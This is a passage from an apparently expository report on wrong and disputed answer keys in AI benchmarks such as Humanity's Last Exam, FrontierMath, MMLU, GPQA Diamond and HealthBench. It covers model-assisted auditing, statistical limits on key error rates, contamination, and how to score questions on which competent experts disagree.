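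Flaws in reasoning are also harder to agree on than wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares two independent sets of labels for AI solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE. For solutions covered by both sets, the labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. An audit that counts faulty explanations will probably report more errors than one that counts only wrong answers, and a second team would be less likely to reproduce its count.

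### Why scores rose after the revision

Zhai and colleagues report that scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average after the revision. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. The order of the models barely changed, so the errors had mainly lowered all the models' scores. On questions with revised wording or answers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

These gains are weaker evidence for the corrections than they appear, because the revisers had access to models' answers and models proposed some of the repairs. If an expert adopted a model's mistaken answer, other models that make the same mistake would score higher against the new answer key. There is no sign that the revisers favoured models from their own company, Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its competitors.

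Two models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, which gives some reason for caution. If 26% of the questions changed, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the repaired ones. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the figures are about 24% and 43%.

One innocent explanation is adversarial filtering, which let in easy questions if their keys were wrong. Once its key is corrected, such a question is easier than most others in the set. The unchanged group also contains the 689 uncertain questions, some of which may still have wrong keys. But the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that revisers relied too much on the models.

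A better test would be to give the revised questions to new experts who haven't seen either the old or the new answers. If the revisions were right and these experts don't share the models' mistakes, their answers should match the new ones more often than the old ones.

### Testing the makers' defence

The benchmark's makers argue that some questions draw on their writers' hands-on experiments, which outside reviewers can't check in the literature. This is a fair objection to an auditor who rejects an answer only because no paper supports it. It is a weaker objection to FutureHouse's audit, which flagged answers that directly conflicted with published evidence. The experimenter may be right and the literature wrong, but a model then loses a point for giving the best-supported published answer.

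The defence also fits poorly with how the makers describe the benchmark. The *Nature* version says each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An unpublished result can be unambiguous, but an outsider can't easily verify it without the data. The makers could test this defence by identifying the questions that rest on unpublished work and reporting their disagreement rate separately.

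Some disputed answers concern public documents. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant American standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring immediate use for ampules. The dispute is about what the standard requires, so laboratory experience wouldn't settle it.

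Practical experience can also make an author's answer worse. Zhai and colleagues describe a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The author answered that it would be below 1, because graphics processors produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The revisers changed the answer to exactly 1, which follows from the formula:

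acceptance rate = min(1, target probability / draft probability) = min(1, 1) = 1

The author was describing an effect that occurs on real hardware, but the question was about the algorithm. The original answer might have been defensible if the question had been about a particular implementation. From experience, the author made an assumption that solvers had no reason to share.

The makers also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for independent proof. This argument can apply to at most the 24% of HLE that is multiple-choice. It is strongest when one option is clearly better than the rest, even if nobody would have given it as the answer to an open question.

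One of FutureHouse's examples is a question that asks which foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on". The answer key gives nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find a record of this, and a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects had found aphids and occasionally pollen. The question writer's explanation cites several papers that report nectar feeding. It also rules out three of the other foods because they come from New Zealand, where, according to the explanation, no snakefly has ever been found.

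The question asks about recorded observations, so one good record would make the answer key right, whatever snakeflies usually eat. FutureHouse's failure to find a record is evidence against the key, but not proof. Someone who knew where snakeflies live could narrow the choice to nectar or fungus and reasonably prefer nectar, but the question's author could settle the matter by producing the paper that contains the record.

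If a question does ask for the best option, the makers could show several specialists the options without the answer key. If most of them independently chose the keyed option, the defence would be much stronger for that question. If they split evenly, "most plausible" would mean little more than the question writer's preference.

Both defences may explain part of the gap between the one-dissenter figure of 25% and the settled figure of 18%. They can't easily explain the 18% itself, because authors had a chance to make these arguments before the makers counted those questions.

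### What the 689 uncertain questions imply

Zhai and colleagues called a question uncertain if resolving it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, expertise they lacked, or settling a continuing disagreement among experts. Many of these questions might be good, but this group of experts couldn't establish whether they were.

The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in engineering, the humanities and other subjects went to the uncertain set. This explains only part of the uncertainty, because those other subjects contain about 550 of HLE's questions and the uncertain set contains 689. Physics was covered, but about two thirds of the answers to physics questions that didn't pass the first stage remained uncertain.

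HLE's makers keep such a question unless its reviewers agree that it is wrong. Zhai and colleagues require positive evidence that the question and answer are right. They argue that including a bad question distorts scores, while leaving out a good one only reduces coverage. But the hardest questions are also the most difficult to verify, so a set containing only those that available experts could confirm may underrepresent the questions HLE set out to collect.

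The overall error rate depends heavily on how the 689 uncertain questions are counted. If all of them were sound, roughly 26% of HLE would still have needed a change to its wording or answer. If all were faulty, the figure would be about 54%. The uncertain questions also carry 28% of the marks, enough to determine which of two models ranks higher when their scores are a few points apart.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that some questions in benchmarks other than HLE have no stable single best answer, for example because the answer depends on a convention. It suggests that such questions may still be usable in preference training, where mistakes average out over many examples, but are poor for benchmarks, where each label counts as the truth. This is a reason to leave HLE's uncertain questions out of the main score and report results on them separately.

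Zhai and colleagues labelled each uncertain question with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it, so that others can continue the work. The benchmark's makers also plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, that incorporates public feedback. Some uncertain questions may need only a reviewer who knows the right paper, and others may need only a sentence stating a missing assumption. But if specialists interpret a question the same way, know the same evidence and still disagree, another reviewer only adds another opinion.

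## Using AI models to find wrong answers in the key

The amount of time experts have limits every audit of this kind. AI models can now check all the questions first, so experts need to examine only the answers the models flag as wrong. On one prominent benchmark, this kind of review found about six times as many errors as the benchmark's makers had estimated.

### FrontierMath's error rate

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with over 60 mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the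 original estimate of the error rate as 7%, which includes fatally ambiguous wording, mistakes in the key and mistakes in the program that checks answers. At that point, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A human review followed. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives the outcome in June:

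| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The revision therefore affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. If the 7% and the 42% cover the same kinds of error, the earlier reviews had caught only about one error in six. Typical problems take a researcher several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't redo the whole derivation can easily miss a small error.

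Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on version 2, while the models' rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A model that solved 87% of the sound problems but was marked wrong on every faulty one would have scored about 50% on the original Tiers 1–3.

The errors had also distorted a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, and guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later revision left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged. The two 57% figures match partly by coincidence, since models could have solved some faulty problems, but many of the problems that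 seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

Audits that rely on models are becoming more common. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam used models' attempts at the questions to help find suspect answers, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark are broken. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced an Epoch AI initiative to review the quality of other groups' benchmarks.

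### Letting models choose what experts read

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Several models answer every question without seeing the key, or one model reviews each key directly.
2. A rule picks out disputed questions, such as those where all the models give the same answer and it differs from the key.
3. Experts examine the disputed questions and keep, correct or remove each one.

Before models were good enough for the first step, people had to read every question. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes how experts re-labelled part of MMLU by hand, checking whether each question and its options were clear and whether the keyed answer was right. The corrected set, MMLU-Redux, now also provides known errors for testing automatic methods.

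In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared AI models' answers with the MMLU answer key, as described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. Yue and Vance judged the key wrong on 63 of these and left the other six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and for the other, the experts chose an answer that differed from both the key's and the models'.

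One of the wrong keys was for a question about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. In the key, US net exports and GDP both fall, but the models answered that only net exports would fall. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The screen's precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, was at least 91% (63 of 69). Its recall, the share of all faulty items that it flags, was much lower. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them (40%).

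Unanimous opposition found 63 wrong keys. If that is 40% of all the wrong keys, the total is roughly 158, or 3% of the 5,406 questions. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are obvious to experts are likely to be obvious to models too, so the 40% is likely too high.

Another screen had similar recall. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flawed questions using the probabilities that small models assign to each option. On 373 questions that also appear in MMLU-Redux, its signals found two to four of the nine that experts had marked as flawed. Nine is too few for a precise estimate, but both results suggest that screening by models can miss more than half of the errors.

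### What the flagged questions look like

A model may flag a question even when the key is correct. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to audit 612 medical questions, grouped by how 12 models had done on them. The auditor saw each question, its options and the key, but not the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

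| Group | Questions | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models miss | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All 12 models solve (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 upheld flags, only 25 concerned a wrong or outdated key. The others concerned questions that needed clearer wording or had more than one defensible answer. Replacing the keyed answer with the answer the models favoured would not fix these questions.

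Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved slightly ahead of the other. This fits the FrontierMath result and suggests that such errors lower most models' scores by similar amounts. They still matter when models' scores are close or when someone wants to know how far a score is from the maximum.

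When every model fails an image question, that is also a useful warning about the official answer, but how useful depends on the type of question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied VQA v2, in which ten people answered each question about a picture. At most three of the ten gave the official answer in 13% of all questions and in 53% of those that every model failed. One official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people gave, while models answered "looking at computer" or "standing". Official answers to yes-or-no questions were rarely in dispute, even when every model failed. Using a slightly looser threshold, the paper found disputes in 0.2% of all yes-or-no questions and 1% of those that every model failed.

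The same paper found fewer disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2, although more were expected because AdVQA's makers had kept questions that fooled models. The way people write and check questions can therefore outweigh the tendency of adversarial filtering to collect bad keys.

### Finding faults in patterns of right and wrong answers

Truong and colleagues flag questions without looking at what they ask. Their input is a table that records which models got which questions right according to the key. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the results must follow what statisticians call the Rasch model:

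P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and z_j is the question's difficulty. Under this formula, more able models do better on every question, so success on one question should never correlate with failure on the others.

Stronger models usually do better on a question, but a wrong key can reverse this. Suppose weak models know the true answer to a four-option question 40% of the time, strong models know it 90% of the time, and mistakes fall evenly on the other three options. If the key is right, the success rate rises from 40% to 90% as models improve. If the key lists one of the other options, the success rate falls from 20% to about 3%, because strong models rarely choose that option.

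Truong and colleagues use three statistics to detect such questions. The first is the average correlation between models' results on a question and their results on each of the others. The second is how far the question's association with the rest of the benchmark exceeds chance, and the third is the correlation between results on the question and the models' total scores. They rank questions by how far these values fall below the expected range, and experts read them in that order. A model can read the questions first and write a short justification for the experts to check.

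In the best result across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions that experts inspected had evident flaws. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method, the flaws include ambiguous questions and failures of the automatic grader as well as wrong keys. Grading failures are otherwise laborious to find, because someone has to read the models' responses too.

Truong and colleagues tested recall on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked invalid. Their statistics found many of the invalid questions early in the list, more than simpler methods did, but the rate of discovery then fell quickly. Each statistic missed some invalid questions.

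The method misses some wrong answers for a mathematical reason. If every model fails a question, the scores on it do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. The method therefore cannot flag these questions, which are exactly the ones Yue and Vance's rule would pick out, so the two methods are worth using together. The statistics can also flag a sound question if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. For example, a small model trained on Thai texts might correctly answer a question on Thai law that larger models with higher total scores get wrong.

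### Better recall and the cost of false alarms

Newer models are much better at finding errors when they review work directly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured this in *Verifying the Verifiers* with CRED, a benchmark that tests whether models can find errors in economics papers on the effects of public policies. On papers with a single error, early reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The minimum cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

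Economics papers differ from answer keys, but the progress suggests that models can find more than the 40% of wrong answers that unanimous opposition catches. A reviewer can examine the reasoning behind the key, while a check for unanimity uses only the models' answers.

High recall is not enough if the model also flags many correct keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model finds 99% of them. If it also flags 5% of the correct keys, it flags about 97 in total, and only about half of those are wrong. If it flags 1% of the correct keys, 84% of the flagged keys are wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. There is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall.

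They also found that recall drops when a paper contains several errors. This is less of a problem for short benchmark questions, which a model can review one at a time. The models' stated confidence is a more serious problem, because it was too unreliable to show when a person could safely skip the review. A benchmark team that accepted every objection made with "95% confidence" would have little idea how many correct answers it was replacing.

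### What a high score shows about the key

A model's score also limits how many wrong keys a benchmark can contain, even if no one reviews a single question. Let e be the key error rate, s the model's score, and m the probability that the model matches a wrong key. The model can at best match all the right keys, which make up a share 1 − e of the questions, and it matches a share m of the wrong ones. So:

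s ≤ (1 − e) + em

Rearranging gives:

e ≤ (1 − s) / (1 − m)

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, 95.45%, or nine misses on 198 questions. Vals AI last updated the page in September 2026 and has since archived it because scores had saturated. If the model matches one in ten of the key's wrong answers, at most about 5% of the key is wrong. The table shows how this limit depends on m, for this score and for the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis reports for the best model.

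| Probability of matching a wrong key (m) | Limit at a score of 95.45% | Limit at a score of 96.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 37% |

An m of 0.1 is high if the author's mistakes and the model's are unrelated, because a model that finds the true answer 95% of the time would match any particular wrong option less than 2% of the time. But m is higher when a mistake is common in textbooks, and it may be about 0.5 when a question has two defensible answers and the key lists only one. The limit is therefore looser for ambiguous questions than for plainly wrong keys.

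At m = 0.1, the result agrees with the 7 unreliable questions (3.5%) that Recchia and colleagues found in GPQA Diamond. It also supports Rein's guess that the share of sound questions is near the top of the 74% to 100% range. But the same evidence shows that Vals AI's leaderboard now provides little information, because its ten best models are within 4.5 questions of each other, fewer than the 7 questions with unreliable keys.

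The formula can also test claims about error rates. *Humanity's Last Hallucination*, a self-published audit, reports that at least 26% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are defective. To score 95.45%, the model would have to match the key on at least 82% of those questions. That is possible if most of the defects are like the badly phrased question about Kraus operators, where the intended answer was still clear. If most of them are wrong answers in the key, it is very unlikely unless the model has seen the key.

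For FrontierMath, m should be close to zero, because the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Claude Fable 5's score of 87% therefore means that at most about 13% of the answers in Tiers 1–3 are still wrong. The formula was not useful for the original version in 2025, because the best single run scored 29%, which put the limit at over 70%.

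### How memorised keys break the limit

A model that has memorised the answer key will match wrong keys as readily as right ones. If it has memorised half the keys and matches one in ten of the wrong keys it hasn't memorised, then m, the share of wrong keys it matches, is 0.55, and up to 10% of the keys could be wrong at a score of 95.45%. If it has memorised 90% of the keys, up to about 50% could be wrong at the same score. A model that has memorised every key scores 100% however many are wrong.

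Contamination of this kind varies greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, can reproduce benchmark questions and answers. It reports ordinary scores beside "Anti-Hack" scores, which adjust for what a model can reproduce. In one set of MMLU results, the adjustment lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score from 86.9% to 76.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 81.1% to 80.5%.

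Memorisation also makes wrong keys harder to find, because a model that has learned a wrong answer from the key will repeat it. Under Yue and Vance's rule, one contaminated model out of 12 is enough to keep a wrong key off the list. Requiring only ten of the 12, for example, to give an answer different from the key's would be more robust but would also produce more false alarms.

Researchers can estimate m directly by testing models on questions whose wrong answers in the key have already been corrected. If a model often gives the old, wrong answer to these questions, and an uncontaminated model of similar ability doesn't, the first model has probably memorised the key. MMLU-Redux has enough corrected answers for this test, but GPQA Diamond has only seven known doubtful questions, which is too few.

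### When models share a mistake

Agreement among 12 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent experts, because the models have learned from much of the same material. Models can have very similar abilities, as Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath showed. Of the 165 problems that some model had solved by October 2025, 140 had solutions from at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch compared. GPT-5 attempted the whole set 32 times and solved only one problem that nothing else had solved.

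Models with similar abilities may still make different mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* has data from 71 models on 13,868 questions, but it records only whether each answer was right or wrong. That isn't enough to judge a disputed key, because we need to know whether the models that missed a question chose the same option.

About 5,250 of Yue and Vance's questions probably had correct keys, and all 12 models agreed on a different answer for at most six of them. Strong models from three companies therefore shared a mistake on no more than about 1 in 900 of these questions. This is why their agreement on a different answer was such a reliable sign of a wrong key on MMLU, whose questions such models find easy.

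Agreement is far less reliable on harder material and with weaker models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each medical question it tested. On three standard benchmarks, all eight answers matched on 55–59% of questions, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark, all eight matched on 29% of questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong according to the key.

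Some of these "wrong" answers may be right and the key wrong, as *From Small to Large* suggests. But errors in the key can't explain most of the MedXpertQA result unless the key is extraordinarily bad, because unanimous answers contradicted it on about 23% of all the questions. Even if 5% of the key's answers were wrong and the candidates unanimously rejected every one of them, fewer than a quarter of the objections would be right. The rule had a precision of 91% on MMLU, but in that case it would send experts mostly false alarms, on questions that are also the hardest for them to judge.

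Telling a model to argue the other side doesn't reliably expose a shared mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them evidence that had been retrieved against their answer worked better, reversing 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones. The second reviewer in *From Small to Large* cleared only 11 of 136 flags, but that result calls for caution because the reviewer was told to defend the key and may have had no new evidence to defend it with.

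Models should also not decide disputes in which one of the answers is their own, because AI judges tend to prefer their own output. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. Almost half of the effects had largely disappeared, but this preference had become stronger.

### Unflagged questions and deferential reviewers

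If experts examine only the questions where the models' answers differ from the key, any wrong key that matches the models' answers stays in the benchmark. Corrections made this way also push scores upward, because models gain points when a project replaces a wrong key that differed from their answers, but keep the points they earned by matching other wrong keys. Part of any rise in scores after such a revision therefore comes from how the questions were selected for review.

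The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of undisputed questions. *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all 12 models had solved, and its auditor flagged none. With a sample this small, the true fault rate could still be as high as 5%. The auditor was also an AI model, so it may accept the same wrong answers as the models that solved the questions. Human experts who answer the sample blind would be a more independent check.

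Experts who know what the models answered may defer to them. Suppose the models dispute 100 answers in the key, 30 of which are right. If experts would have upheld all 30 on their own but defer to the models on three in ten of them, the project will replace nine right answers with wrong ones and count them as corrections.

Hiding where each answer came from reduces this risk. An expert can work out the answer first, then see the key's answer and the models' answer, unlabeled and in random order, and explain which is right. Mixing in some undisputed questions prevents the expert from assuming that every key answer is suspect. If the expert still can't decide between the two answers, the models' agreement shouldn't be used to choose one.

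## When competent experts give different answers

Experts can still disagree after they have corrected their mistakes and the question is clear. Two doctors may agree about a patient's test results, yet one recommends treatment now and the other a second test, because they weigh side effects and delay differently. Correcting the answer key can't settle such cases, because neither answer is a mistake. Such disagreements are common in medical advice and professional work, which OpenAI's 2025 benchmarks HealthBench and GDPval cover.

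### Medical advice

HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, who wrote a list of criteria for each conversation instead of a single correct answer. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information. A model grader decides which criteria the response meets, and the score is:

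score = total points for the criteria met / total positive points available

A response that ignores the fear of needles and invents a clinical detail, but meets every other criterion, scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 22, or 36%.

Physicians also judged whether sample responses met 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians had applied the same criterion to the same response. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They called a criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians who did so at random would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36. Physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a response meets it.

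GPT-4.1, the model grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The measure was macro F1, which gives performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, even when one verdict is more common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The 13.4% rate doesn't show that doctors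 agree about contested treatments, because two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response admits the uncertainty.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. All nine model graders agreed with the final labels more closely (F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.76).

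This comparison favors the models because Hisada and colleagues scored them against labels in which the physicians' disagreements had been settled, but compared the physicians' original verdicts with each other. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the final label. If the final labels kept every verdict on which the physicians agreed, the average physician matched about 88% of them (75.6% plus half of 24.4%), which is at least as high as the best model's score. That figure favors the physicians, however, because their own verdicts went into the final labels.

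### Professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. To grade a model, another expert in the occupation sees the request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's verdict, H, is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is:

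agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen the better piece by flipping a coin. An automated grader based on GPT-5 reached 65.7% agreement with the humans, and did worse on work by OpenAI's strong models. Both kinds of agreement were lower for more capable models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a professional's. Experts therefore agreed least in the close comparisons that determine whether a model has caught up with them.

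Graders can also disagree without overlooking anything. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A grader who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about layout could rank the same two presentations in opposite orders.

Professionals differ even more when they start from scratch. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different analysts' valuations of the same companies, using each as the answer key for another. The median score was 0.33, meaning only a third of the compared quantities fell within the usual tolerances. Analysts' figures for the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, were close enough in 66% of comparisons, but their figures for a company's overall cost of capital, which requires judgment, were close enough in only 13%. Some valuations used data from different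 years, but the median was still 0.33 among those from the same year.

### Ways to handle a split

A majority vote is the simplest method, but on matters of judgment the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of a profession favours one answer and the rest favour another, a random panel of five will have a majority for the less popular answer 32% of the time.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, has a third expert settle disagreements between two graders, and revises the grading criteria if kappa falls below 0.6. Adjudication of this kind works better when one grader has missed something than when the two have different priorities, because then the third expert only casts the deciding vote. Publishing the original votes beside the final label lets readers see that the experts were split.

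Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), three experts read 24 papers. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.92 on which research design a paper used and 0.75 on how credibly the paper applied it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a study in which experts' agreement on whether answers were correct rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when the researchers split the answers into separate legal points.

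Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks. The tasks average 71 pass-or-fail criteria each, most of which state the expected value or property. On a sample of important criteria, experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time by GDPval's measure, and the model grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. This shows that experts can tell whether work meets a criterion, but not that the criterion is right or that the list covers everything that matters. For example, Hisada and colleagues found that one set of criteria in HealthBench both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication.

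Sometimes experts give different answers only because the question lacks context. In one conversation about chest pain, a HealthBench criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 model responses written for Japan met it. When Hisada and colleagues changed the criterion to the Japanese number, 48 did. A Brazilian doctor and a Japanese doctor would each have been right to give their own country's number, and they would agree if the question named the country.

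For numerical judgments, a benchmark can accept a range. Lu and colleagues require a balance sheet to balance exactly, but give full marks for any cost of capital within the range that professionals use. The scores rank people in the expected order, with senior analysts averaging 88, junior analysts 66 and finance students 43. However, an estimate outside the range loses marks even if it later proves right.

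Dropping disputed items makes a dataset look more reliable almost by definition. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had computer science students rate AI responses one at a time and also choose between pairs. Removing the roughly 10% of items with the largest disagreements raised kappa from 0.43–0.48 to about 0.70. But only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other, so many of these items might have been usable with a different question.

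Keeping only what experts agree on can also make a test less informative. In OpenAI's results for seven of its models, scores ranged from 32% to 60% on the full HealthBench but from 83% to 93% on the version with only consensus criteria. The consensus criteria cover different behaviour, which is another likely cause of the higher, more closely grouped scores.

The remaining option is to keep the full distribution of labels, meaning the share of experts who gave each answer.

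### Scoring a 3–2 split

Suppose three of five cardiologists say a patient should start a drug now, and two say the patient should wait for another test. Two models each answer the same question 100 times. Majority scoring compares only each model's most common answer with the experts' most common answer. Distribution scoring here uses the total variation distance between the model's shares and the experts' shares. With two options, this is the difference between the two shares for either option.

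| | Start now | Wait | Majority scoring | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 95% | 5% | Correct | 0.35 |
| Model B | 45% | 55% | Wrong | 0.15 |

Model A wins under majority scoring. Model B wins under distribution scoring because it matches the split among the experts more closely, even though it slightly favors the minority answer.

The second result is unreliable with only five experts. If 80% of all cardiologists favoured starting now, a panel of five would still split 3–2 in favour about 20% of the time. Model A's distance from the split among all cardiologists would then be 0.15 and model B's 0.35, which reverses their ranking. Distribution scoring therefore needs many more raters per item than majority scoring.

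### What each choice teaches a model

Training on the majority answer teaches the model always to say "start", even though two of the five experts would wait. Keeping all five labels doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the model says "start" with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for matching an expert chosen at random. Its expected reward is:

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so the model still learns always to give the majority answer. To learn the 60–40 split, it needs a different objective, such as minimising cross-entropy:

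−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.6.

A model that reproduced the split would give poor medical advice. Of 100 identical patients, it would tell about 60, chosen at random, to start the drug and the rest to wait. It would be more useful to explain that specialists differ and what the choice depends on, such as how the patient feels about side effects. The labels don't contain that explanation, so teaching it also requires collecting the experts' reasons.

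When an adjudicator settles disagreements between experts, a model trained on the resulting labels learns the adjudicator's priorities. If the project uses a narrow list of criteria, the model learns to satisfy the list, possibly at the expense of anything the list omits. If the project drops disputed items, the model trains only on questions with settled answers and may be just as confident on unsettled ones.

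Accepting any answer within the experts' range teaches a model what professionals usually say. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on attempts at their valuation tasks, its valuations improved, but its judgment still lagged behind its ability to build the spreadsheet. They suggest that such training can teach a model which values are plausible more easily than the reasoning behind them.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

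Researchers often claim that agreement between people limits a model's measured performance. By this reasoning, if two experts agree on 70% of items, a model can't meaningfully score above 70%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in research papers, university lectures and a textbook author's slides.

The claim has some basis. No model can perfectly predict partly random labels, so noisy labels limit a model's measured score. Models also tend to score lower on tasks where people agree less, and for a long time most models scored below human agreement.

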